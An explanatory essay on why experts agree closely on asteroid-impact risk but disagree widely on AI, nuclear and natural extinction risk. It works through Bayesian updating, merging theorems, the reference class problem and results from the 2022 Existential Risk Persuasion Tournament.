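# How historical data and precedent affect expert agreement on catastrophic risks

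## Why shared data should bring experts together

Catastrophic risks are possible events that would kill a large part of humanity or end it, such as a large asteroid impact, a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, or a loss of control over advanced AI. Governments and foundations want probabilities for such events because a one-in-ten chance this century justifies a very different budget from a one-in-a-million chance. How closely experts agree on those probabilities depends heavily on the hazard. Their estimates for asteroid impacts are close together, while well-informed people differ by factors of ten to a hundred on the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI.

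Historical data is the usual explanation for why experts agree more about asteroid risk than about AI risk. Asteroids have left craters, and astronomers can count the asteroids still in orbit. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so everyone who estimates the risk relies on judgement. The explanation assumes that people who start with very different views will come to agree once they have seen enough of the same evidence. This is a hypothesis about how people learn, and statisticians have shown that it holds only under conditions that are stricter than they look.

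### Anchors, experts and two kinds of distance

An empirical anchor is an observation, record or tested model that people with different starting views accept as bearing on a probability. A list of every great flood on a river is an anchor for two engineers if both think it relevant, but not if one of them thinks the river has changed too much. A record yields a base rate, which is how often a given kind of event has happened per year or per case. Somebody has to decide which past cases count as that kind of event, and those cases are the reference class. A prior is the probability a person assigns before seeing the evidence in question.

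Most of the estimates come from domain experts and superforecasters. Domain experts are chosen for what they know about the hazard, regardless of their forecasting record. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, they typically came from academic departments, research labs and think tanks, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Superforecasters are chosen for their record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions. The term comes from a four-year tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) recounts that the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers identified the top 2% of their volunteers there and put them in teams. Neither credential is ideal for a question about the year 2100, because experts may never have had a forecast scored and superforecasters earned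 their scores on questions with much shorter horizons.

Convergence means that people's probability estimates get closer together over time, though people can converge on a mistake. The between-group gap is the difference or ratio between the medians of two groups. For human extinction by 2100, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports a median of 6% among the tournament's domain experts and 1% among its superforecasters, a sixfold gap. The within-group spread is how far estimates differ inside one group, for example the ratio of the 95th to the 5th percentile. Suppose five experts answer 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40%, and five forecasters each answer a tenth of one of those figures, in the same order. The medians differ tenfold, but the highest and lowest answers within each group differ fortyfold.

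### Why people agree

People can reach the same estimate because they have seen the same evidence, followed the same procedure, or felt pressure to conform, but only shared evidence is a reason to trust the estimate.

Ten analysts who use a standard model with the same default inputs will get the same answer, whether or not it is right. Some procedures reward agreement directly. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose a method for questions that nobody can score for decades. Organisers randomly assign top forecasters to separate teams and ask each team to predict the median of the other team's judgments, which gives them feedback within days. They acknowledge that the method has "no objective truth", only an "intersubjective" one. They want to give such scores credibility only where the scores show statistical value, for instance by predicting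 objective indicators, and they report a high short-run correlation with ordinary accuracy scores. That is a decent argument for the method, but it relies on checking the scores against outcomes, which nobody can do yet for a catastrophe in 2090.

Pressure to conform can bring experts' estimates together without any formal procedure. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's has to defend it in front of colleagues, and moving towards the middle is easier. An outsider who sees only the final numbers cannot tell whether conformity or evidence produced the agreement.

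Even honest agreement among experts is weaker evidence than their number suggests if they all rely on the same data. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) retells an example of Tetlock's in which ten advisers each give President Obama a 70% chance that a raid on Osama bin Laden will succeed. If all ten have read the same file, the president should put the chance at 70%, since nine of the advisers have added nothing. If each has a different piece of information, he should go higher. In the extreme case, where all ten started from even odds and hold fully independent evidence, multiplying their 7-to-3 odds together gives more than 4,000 to 1. So when shared data bring ten experts to the same view, their agreement adds nothing to the support the data already provide.

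### Two experts and one record

A small model illustrates how shared data can bring experts together. Suppose that an event occurs at random, at a constant but unknown average of λ times a year. The number of events in T years then follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability of exactly k events is (λT)^k · e^(−λT) / k!. A convenient way to represent an expert's beliefs about λ is a gamma distribution, with density proportional to λ^(a−1) · e^(−bλ), where a is the shape, b is the rate (in years), and the mean is a/b.

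To update, the expert multiplies the prior density by the probability of the observed record. The exponents of λ and of e both add, so the result is another gamma distribution, with shape a + k, rate b + T and mean (a + k)/(b + T). In effect, the prior is an imaginary record of a events in b years that the expert pools with the real one.

Suppose Expert A's prior has shape 1 and rate 10 years, as if A had seen one event in a decade. Expert B's prior has shape 1 and rate 1,000 years, so their initial estimates of how often the event occurs differ by a factor of 100.

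| Record both experts see | A's mean (events a year) | B's mean (events a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/10 = 0.1 | 1/1,000 = 0.001 | 100 |
| No events in 80 years | 1/90 ≈ 0.011 | 1/1,080 ≈ 0.0009 | 12 |
| 30 events in 1,000 years | 31/1,010 ≈ 0.031 | 31/2,000 ≈ 0.016 | 2 |

Eighty years without an event narrow the gap between expert A's and expert B's estimates by a surprising amount. Nearly all of the change is in A's estimate, because A expected about eight events in that time. B expected hardly any, so B's estimate barely changes.

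A and B have the same shape, so the number of events cancels out of the ratio, leaving (1,000 + T)/(10 + T). A thousand years with no events would also bring their estimates within a factor of 2, but both estimates would be much lower. The thirty events make both experts more confident. The standard deviation of each expert's belief, as a share of its mean, is 1/√(a + k), which is 100% after a record with no events and about 18% after thirty.

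A quiet record does not always bring experts together. Suppose a third expert, C, has shape 0.01 and rate 10 years. C's mean is 0.001, the same as B's, but C puts about 94% of the probability on rates below one event in 10,000 years, and the mean comes from a small chance that the rate is much higher. Roughly, C thinks the event is probably impossible, but not all that rare if it is possible. After 80 quiet years, A's estimate is 1/90 and C's is 0.01/90. They are still exactly a hundredfold apart, and would be after 80,000 quiet years. After 30 events in 1,000 years, A's estimate is 31/1,010 and C's is 30.01/1,010, a difference of about 3%. In a disagreement of this sort, the ratio between the estimates depends only on the number of events, not on the length of the record. Many disagreements about catastrophes that have never happened look more like the one between A and C than the one between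 A and B.

### When nothing has happened

A record without events still limits how likely the event can be, and the limit has a simple form. Take n independent trials, each with probability p of the event. The chance of seeing no event in any of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Ask how large p can be before that chance drops below 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so if an event has not occurred in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. The medical article *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise take a run of operations without a complication as proof that a technique is safe.

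If each year is treated as a trial, 80 years without an event put an upper bound of about 3.75% on the annual probability (3.7% without the approximation), or one event in 27 years. That casts doubt on A's starting estimate of 0.1 a year, but it doesn't help choose between A's and B's posterior means, because both are below the bound, as is an estimate of one in a million. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 a year through observation alone would take 30,000 years without an event.

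*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) advises against replacing experts' priors with a neutral one, because different "noninformative" priors can lead to conflicting recommendations when the count is zero. After 80 event-free trials, a uniform prior on p gives a mean of 1/82, or 1.2%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard noninformative choice, gives 0.5/81, or 0.6%, about half as much. The paper also warns against using the upper bound as a cautious estimate, since the caution can backfire once the figure enters a further calculation. It recommends that people openly put all their information into the prior. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle the disagreement between A and B, because they have different information.

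### The merging theorem

The hope that shared data will lead people to agree is older than any of these tournaments. In 1954 Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, claimed that a person who updates by Bayes' rule will eventually learn the truth, provided they don't start by giving it zero probability and the observations are informative. Two such people with the same observations would eventually have to agree. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a precise theorem about agreement in 1962.

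QuantEcon's open lecture *Merging of Opinions* presents the result using two people with probability distributions P and Q over all possible infinite sequences of observations. Both people see the same first n observations and update. The distance between them is then the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event in the whole future. The theorem's main condition is absolute continuity, which means that any event with probability zero under P must also have probability zero under Q. If this condition holds, the distance shrinks to zero as n grows, with probability 1 under Q. If it also holds in reverse, both people are certain in advance that their opinions will merge.

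The proof tracks the probability that Q gave to the data so far divided by the probability that P gave to them. Under absolute continuity, this ratio converges to a finite, positive number. New observations then no longer favour either person, which is possible only if the two are making the same predictions.

QuantEcon simulates a sceptic who initially expects heads 11% of the time and an optimist who expects 89%, with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 flips, their predictions for the next flip are about one percentage point apart. The total variation distance between their beliefs has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. It shrinks with the square root of the number of flips, so halving it would take four times as many, and no catastrophe provides even 600 trials. Strictly, the 1962 theorem does not cover a coin with one fixed bias, because both people give any exact value of the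 bias zero probability, but a different theorem covers this case.

Absolute continuity is also a stronger condition than it looks. Suppose one person is certain that a coin lands heads 20% of the time and another is certain of 80%. The distance between their beliefs is 1 at the start and still 1 after a billion flips, because each attributes any run of results to luck. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni show in *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging as well as sufficient. Miller and Sanchirico argue in *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* that merging fails for typical pairs of priors, so a theory of learning needs substantive restrictions on people's initial beliefs.

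Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarizes the theorem as the claim that all rational "(and not too opinionated)" agents will agree given enough common data. The qualification in parentheses is important. Stewart and Nielsen (2018), in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, point out that Bayesians use merging results to answer the complaint that priors are merely subjective, but that these results apply to priors that are already sufficiently similar. Merging also does not guarantee truth. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) observes that the theorem, on its Bayesian reading, concerns only a Bayesian's own beliefs and has no link to what the world will do.

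### Agreeing on the data and not on what they mean

In the 2022 tournament, neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, call this puzzling if the participants were Bayesians, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed. However, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that even perfectly rational people who share endless data can disagree forever if they are slightly unsure how to interpret it.

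Suppose a technology is either dangerous or safe, and two experts watch a long series of tests, each of which gives an alarm or an all-clear. In the textbook version, both experts know that a dangerous technology sets off alarms in 70% of tests and a safe one in 30%, so they can learn which it is by counting the alarms.

The experts might instead have a little doubt about the tests. Expert 1 is 99.9% sure that the tests work as described, with the alarm frequency within half a percentage point of 70% or 30%. Expert 1 assigns the remaining 0.1% to the possibility that the tests are uninformative and any frequency could occur. Expert 2 thinks the same, except that her figures are 72% and 28%. Before any test, Expert 1 gives a one-third chance that the technology is dangerous, and Expert 2 gives two-thirds.

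The tests raise alarms 70% of the time. Expert 1 expected that frequency from a dangerous technology, so he now puts the odds that it is dangerous at about 50,000 to 1. The frequency doesn't match what Expert 2 expected from working tests, whether the technology was dangerous or safe, so she concludes that the tests were uninformative and returns to her earlier probability of two-thirds. More tests will not resolve the disagreement, because both experts already know the frequency perfectly. They will agree on the share of alarms in the next million tests, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem requires, but still disagree about whether the technology is dangerous, which is the question that matters. Before the tests began, each was nearly certain of learning the truth and nearly certain that the other would not.

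Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for every textbook model of this type, some arbitrarily small amount of doubt produces lasting disagreement, but they do not prove that every amount does. In their main family of examples, the outcome depends on how much belief people keep for frequencies far from the expected one. People still come to agree if that belief falls off quickly, as in a normal distribution, but not if it has a fat tail, as in a Pareto distribution. Fat tails arise naturally when people are unsure about the model itself. The paper also shows that when the doubt is small, the two people's beliefs stay close for a long stretch before drifting apart. That may be enough for a hazard with a well-understood record, so the result matters mainly for hazards where the doubt about interpretation was never small.

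Their example is a weapons inspection. Nuclear residue at one site is strong evidence of a covert programme, and residue at three sites looks conclusive. But if inspectors find residue everywhere in the country, a sensible person starts to suspect the instruments. Two inspectors who start to suspect them at different points will draw opposite conclusions from the same findings.

### The reference class problem

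In debates about catastrophes, doubt about interpretation usually becomes an argument over which past cases count. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. One event belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class someone puts it in. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the main accounts of probability all have versions of this problem, including the Bayesian view that probabilities are degrees of belief, though people often treat it as a defect of the view that probabilities are frequencies.

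In the river example, suppose a chronicle lists 30 great floods in 1,000 years, with none in the 80 years since engineers built a dam upstream. Two hydrologists both hold Expert B's prior and accept the whole chronicle as accurate. One counts all 1,000 years and estimates 31/2,000, or about 0.016 floods a year. The other thinks the dam changed the river too much for earlier floods to count, so she uses only the last 80 years and estimates 1/1,080, or about 0.0009. Their estimates differ 17-fold, even though they started with the same prior and the same document and neither made an arithmetical mistake. If the first hydrologist had held Expert A's prior instead, the estimates would differ 33-fold. Each has a base rate, but the chronicle does not bring their estimates together because they disagree about which part of it is relevant, so in effect they are using different data.

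Roth and Tolbert, in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, find that statistical tools can do much to limit the reference class problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot settle a single case. An insurer with a million policies can check whether its categories predict claims, but a person estimating the chance of a nuclear war, after some eighty years without a nuclear attack, has no comparable set of cases.

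Waiting does not necessarily help either. Suppose the dammed river goes another 80 years without a flood, and both hydrologists, still holding B's prior, add those years to their data. The estimate of the one who counts the whole millennium becomes 31/2,080, and that of the one who starts at the dam becomes 1/1,160. The ratio between them rises slightly, from 16.7 to 17.3. If there are still no floods and neither hydrologist reconsiders which years to count, it will keep rising towards 31.

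## A tournament across several hazards: where forecasters agreed and where they did not

If shared data increase agreement, the same forecasters should agree more about hazards with long records than about hazards that have never occurred. Published estimates test this poorly because asteroid specialists and AI specialists are different people who usually answer different questions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is a much fairer test. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked one pool of people about AI, nuclear weapons and natural disasters, using the same definitions and deadlines for each, and had them argue with one another.

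### How the tournament worked

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. (Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reverses the two numbers, but her table lists 88 superforecasters.) A catastrophe meant an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. Perhaps nothing in recorded history would qualify, since the Black Death killed a larger share of the world's people but over a longer period. Extinction meant a human population below 5,000. Participants gave a probability for each by 2030, 2050 and 2100. FRI asked about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens in a one-off survey after the tournament, because its funders worried about information hazards, meaning knowledge that could help someone do harm.

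The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, and the organisers then put superforecasters and experts into separate online groups. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, they then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and everyone debated again and submitted a new individual forecast. Each team also wrote a summary of its members' arguments. FRI paid for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy. Forecasts closed on 31 October.

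The experts were volunteers. Two analysts independently classified the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements. The discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quotes FRI's warning that the people who signed up do not represent the experts in each field. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated preventing extinction as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51% compared with 19%). One commenter suspects that specialists willing to spend months debating extinction with strangers are unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and that this openness raises their estimates. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody tested the participants' personalities.

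### What the two groups predicted

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. "Natural causes" refers to the tournament's "non-anthropogenic" category, which includes asteroids and volcanoes but excludes disease.

| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 2.0 |
| Catastrophe from natural causes | 0.09% | 0.05% | 1.8 |
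| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9.05% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6.0 |

The AI figures come from Hadshar, and the experts' medians for AI represent only about 30 AI specialists. The experts' 0.09% for natural catastrophes deserves some caution because its source, a blog post titled *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023), gives the experts' total as 28.95%, whereas FRI gives 20%.

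For catastrophes, the gap between the groups is largest on AI, as the simple thesis predicts. But the thesis doesn't account for the gap being about the same for nuclear weapons as for natural causes. The experts were about twice as worried as the superforecasters in both cases, even though asteroids and eruptions have left a long physical record and there has never been a nuclear war on anything like the scale in question.

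For extinction, the gap on nuclear war grows to more than sevenfold, nearly as large as the gap on AI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* identifies the effects of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight, as a major source of the disagreement. Two people can roughly agree on how likely a terrible war is and still disagree sharply about whether anyone would survive it. The level of agreement on nuclear war therefore depends on which outcome is being forecast, and the same is true of the other hazards. FRI's summary, that the groups were furthest apart on AI and most similar on nuclear war, measures the gap in percentage points rather than as a ratio.

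The influence of the effective altruism movement doesn't quite explain the pattern of the experts' high figures. In *The Precipice*, a book widely read in that movement, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 10% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear war. The tournament experts' estimate was about a third of Ord's for AI and more than five times his for nuclear war. The gap on nuclear war is even more striking because Ord used a broader definition, which included any permanent destruction of humanity's potential.

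Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological risks and nuclear weapons. This also counts against the idea that each estimate comes from the evidence about its own hazard, since the record of nuclear crises gives no obvious reason to worry more about AI. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, suggested to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that people may differ in how fragile or resilient they think the world is. Such a view would act as a prior on every hazard, and the record of any single hazard would only partly correct it.

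### Four months of argument

The participants exchanged millions of words, but *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence". Even the most active participants rarely changed their minds. FRI contacted a few of them again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most still did not want to revise their forecasts.

One explanation is that the debate was not very good. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, complained that the tournament's 59 questions left too little time for persuasion on each. The organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few key questions, such as when an unaligned AI would become dangerous and how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many of the superforecasters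 he met thought that recent progress in AI was hype of the kind that had disappointed people before, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who doubted that an AI could understand causality. He referred that person to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. He also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he saw only a small part of the tournament.

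A participant from the opposite camp said much the same, which suggests the complaint was more than one person's frustration at failing to persuade people. He thought most of the worried forecasters had only a surface understanding of machine learning, but he agreed that the tournament's format was not suited to examining a particular disagreement in depth. In the comments under FRI's announcement, others described working with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast.

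These are good reasons to think that the tournament understates how far argument can move people. But they don't explain why the groups were further apart on some hazards than on others, since the format was the same for every hazard. A later project gave fewer people much more time on AI alone, and their estimates barely converged either.

McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement on AI was about how powerful AI would become this century. FRI explored a similar question in a survey after the tournament, which asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour of all kinds, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because only some participants answered the survey.) The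 ratio between the groups fell from about 9 to 6. Agreeing on when AGI will arrive would therefore have removed only part of the gap, and most of the disagreement was about what would happen afterwards.

### Agreement about the near future

The forecasters most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. Experts and superforecasters also differed little or not at all in their forecasts for three AI benchmarks in 2030. Karger and colleagues found that forecasters strongly concerned about AI risk made particularly extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones.

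This agreement makes the larger disagreement harder to resolve. If two people give the same probability to every result they will see in the next eight years, no result can show that one of them is the better forecaster. Both may become more worried, or both less, without their views getting any closer. The two experts in the previous section had the same problem, because they agreed on how often the alarm would sound but disagreed on whether the technology was dangerous. To make progress, forecasters need a near-term question that they answer differently.

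Karger and colleagues also report that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. Among the fifth of each group who best predicted other participants' forecasts, the median forecasts of extinction from AI were lower and much closer together, at 0.24% for experts and 0.088% for superforecasters. The experts' median was 2.7 times the superforecasters' in this subset, compared with 7.9 times among all participants. However, the top fifth of the AI experts was only five people. Hadshar also points out that the superforecasters' advantage in predicting others' forecasts came from predicting one another, which may show only that they are a small group who talk to each other a lot. People who are good at guessing the consensus may also tend to hold it themselves.

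### Did they agree wherever there was a record?

The participants largely agreed on how much the world would warm, which climate scientists have modeled extensively. They also gave similar forecasts of how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency, which anyone can extrapolate from past declarations. Their serious disagreements were about global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. These results partly support an early interpretation that both groups used past data correctly wherever it was clear, reached similar answers, and disagreed only about things that had never happened.

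However, the questions with clear data were also mostly the easier ones. Warming over the coming decades is gradual, and emergency declarations are fairly common. The disputed questions differed in several ways at once: they had no precedent, their probabilities were low, and most were about an event at some point before 2100. A better test is to compare rare and terrible events that have a physical record with others that don't. Natural extinction is the obvious well-documented case, since the superforecasters' median for it was only 0.0043%, almost 90 times lower than their median for AI.

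FRI published the individual forecasts, and they are far more scattered than you would guess from the medians. The next table pools the experts and superforecasters and leaves out anyone who answered exactly zero. The first three columns of numbers are chances of extinction by 2100. The last is the ratio of the 95th to the 5th percentile after converting each forecast into an annual risk.

| Cause of extinction | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Ratio |
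|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2.7 | 489,000 |
| Natural causes | 1 in 6.6 million | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100 | 66,500 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 25 | 5,760 |

AI has the widest spread, as expected. But the spread for natural causes is more than 11 times as wide as the spread for nuclear war, so on this measure a record of past events is not enough to make forecasters agree. If it were, natural causes should have the narrowest spread.

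The measure itself has a serious weakness, however, which is that probabilities have no floor above zero. Two people who answer 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million both mean that the thing is not going to happen, and few people have any experience that would help them tell those numbers apart. They still differ by a factor of 100. For AI, most of the ratio comes from answers of this kind. The median annual risk is more than 10,000 times the 5th percentile, while the 95th percentile is only 46 times the median. (It could not be vastly more, since a forecast of 1% by 2100 can only rise a hundredfold before it reaches certainty.)

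The ranking also depends on whether answers of exactly zero are included. Seven of 163 participants gave AI extinction a probability of zero, as did ten of 161 for nuclear extinction and nine of 159 for natural extinction. Most of them were superforecasters, who presumably meant "negligible". Leaving these answers out is sensible, because a 5th percentile of zero makes the ratio infinite. If they were included, this would happen for nuclear and natural extinction, where zeros make up more than 5% of answers. AI, where they make up less than 5%, would have the only finite ratio and therefore the narrowest spread. Since a few people can reverse the ranking by entering 0 instead of 0.0001, it is weak evidence in either direction.

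The upper half of the range avoids this problem, and there the forecasts disagree more about natural causes than about nuclear war or AI. The 95th percentile is about 200 times the median for natural causes, compared with 40 for nuclear war and 46 for AI. At least one in twenty of the people in the table gave natural extinction a chance of about 1% or more by 2100, which is hard to reconcile with how long our species has survived. If the risk had been 1% in every 78-year period, we would have had less than a one in 100 billion chance of lasting 200,000 years. Only survivors can make this calculation, which complicates the inference, but it is hard to believe that many participants had worked through that complication. One participant gave a chance of about 50%, and that answer alone accounts for about 70% of the average annual risk from natural causes.

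It is more likely that these people didn't use the record, or typed a number that felt small, than that they had private evidence about asteroids. In a separate survey, the public's estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when FRI asked for odds, such as one in a million, than when it asked for percentages. An FRI employee, speaking for himself, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities; even so, the effect could still be large. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

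So a historical record leads forecasters to agree only if they know it and can turn it into a number. A superforecaster with 59 questions to answer may well have spent only five minutes on volcanoes.

Measured in percentage points, the distance from the 5th to the 95th percentile is about 1 point for natural causes, 4 for nuclear war and 37 for AI. The order of natural causes and AI fits the simple thesis. Points are usually the better measure for dividing a budget between hazards, because the expected loss is proportional to the probability. A government can ignore a disagreement between 1 in a million and 1 in 100 million, but not one between 1% and 37%. However, forecasts for any hazard that everyone considers unlikely will be close together in percentage points, whether or not the forecasters have a good reason for them. If all the participants thought that an alien invasion had less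 than a 0.01% chance of ending humanity, they would agree to within a hundredth of a point, even without any data.

The medians are much steadier than the individual answers. According to a calculation in the comments under FRI's announcement, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval around the median for total extinction risk was only two to five times the lower end, depending on the group. The interval shows how precisely the sample estimates the median forecast, but not whether that forecast is right. It can be narrow even when the forecasts at either end differ by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

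### Checking the first answers

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could score some of the forecasts. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 resolved questions and finds that the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the difference between the most and least accurate groups as 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The experts and superforecasters both did far better than educated members of the public, but as individuals they failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple algorithms do well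 on both.

The groups differed more on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three language-model benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). It also shows the probability each gave to an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
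|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Each of the four results favours the experts' view of AI progress by between 2 and 4 to 1. All four came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so together they are closer in strength to one result than to four independent ones, whose ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1.

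The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts more accurate for language models but less accurate for climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. These opposite results may help to explain why the two groups were similarly accurate overall.

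FRI had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts deserve more trust. It divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the results don't show that better forecasters were either more or less worried. With 38 questions, many of them unrelated to any catastrophe, the analysis could have missed a modest relationship.

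More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The groups differ on this question, unlike on most of the short-run indicators. The experts gave it a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If Bostrom does affirm it, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he does not, the superforecasters' forecast will have been only slightly better, at 99% against 91%, and hardly anyone would have a reason to change their view.

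## Asteroid impacts and particle colliders: agreement that rests on physics

Participants in the tournament gave very different probabilities for natural extinction, but astronomers who calculate the chance of an asteroid impact usually agree to within a factor of two or three. They can count most of the large asteroids that come near Earth, and they can readily check their theory of how asteroids move by observing them. A long record is a less convincing explanation for agreement about particle colliders. No collider has ever caused a disaster, and the physicists who have studied the question are confident that none will.

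### How often asteroids hit

One estimate of how often asteroids hit comes from craters on the Moon, where there is no weather to wear them away. Geologists can date a surface and count the craters of each size on it. An asteroid usually leaves a crater ten to twenty times its own width, so the count gives an impact rate for each size of asteroid. The rate is rough because a fast asteroid makes a bigger crater than a slow one of the same size, but the estimate doesn't depend on telescopes.

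The other estimate multiplies the number of asteroids that come near Earth by the chance that an average one hits in a given year. Telescopes miss the faint ones, so astronomers must estimate the total. The model in *NEOMOD* (2023) follows 100,000 simulated asteroids from each of several source regions as they drift out of the main belt, between Mars and Jupiter, into orbits near Earth. Its developers calibrated it on detections by the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona. Orbital mechanics then gives the rate at which the simulated asteroids hit Earth. A later version, *NEOMOD 2* (2023), estimates how complete the asteroid catalogue is at each brightness by dividing the number of catalogued objects by the model's total.

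Such a calculation can rest on very few hits. Of the five million objects simulated for *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025), three hit Earth, or about 4 in a billion per object per year. The paper's estimate for all objects over 140 metres across, including undiscovered ones, is 9.1 impacts per 100,000 years, or one every 11,000 years. Two hits would have given 6 per 100,000 years, and four would have given 12. By the usual statistical rule for small counts, three hits are consistent with a true average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 hits, a 14-fold range.

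Even so, the paper finds that recent estimates are broadly similar to the one the astronomer Ernst Öpik published in 1958, when astronomers had found far fewer of these objects. Decades of new data have apparently supported his estimate more than they have changed it.

Surveys have found about 95% of near-Earth asteroids over 1 km. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 known objects and estimates that about 50 remain to be found. *The near-Earth asteroid population from two decades of observations* (Tricarico, 2016) combined nine surveys and estimated a total of 920 ± 10, when other models had about 1,000. That figure counts asteroids above a certain brightness, a common stand-in for a diameter of 1 km. If these large asteroids are as likely to hit Earth as the ones in the simulation, one hits about every 270,000 years. A 2002 estimate put the chance of impact at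 1.7 in a billion per asteroid per year, which gives an interval of about 640,000 years.

The table lists these intervals with those for smaller objects. The 10-metre figure comes from *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026), and the 60-metre figure comes from *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025).

| Diameter | Average interval between impacts |
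|---|---|
| About 10 m | 10 years |
| About 60 m | 5,000 years |
| Over 140 m | 11,000 years |
| Over 1 km | 270,000 to 640,000 years |

Averages like these matter mainly for asteroids that nobody has found. Once astronomers know an asteroid's orbit, they can calculate whether it will hit Earth in the next century. If all 874 of the known large ones are going to miss, the remaining risk comes from the 50 or so unknown ones. The chance that one of those hits in the next hundred years is between 1 in 120,000 and 1 in 50,000, far below the 1 in 2,000 that the tournament's superforecasters gave to natural catastrophes of all kinds by 2100. (The count leaves out objects from other stars and comets that arrive from the outer solar system.)

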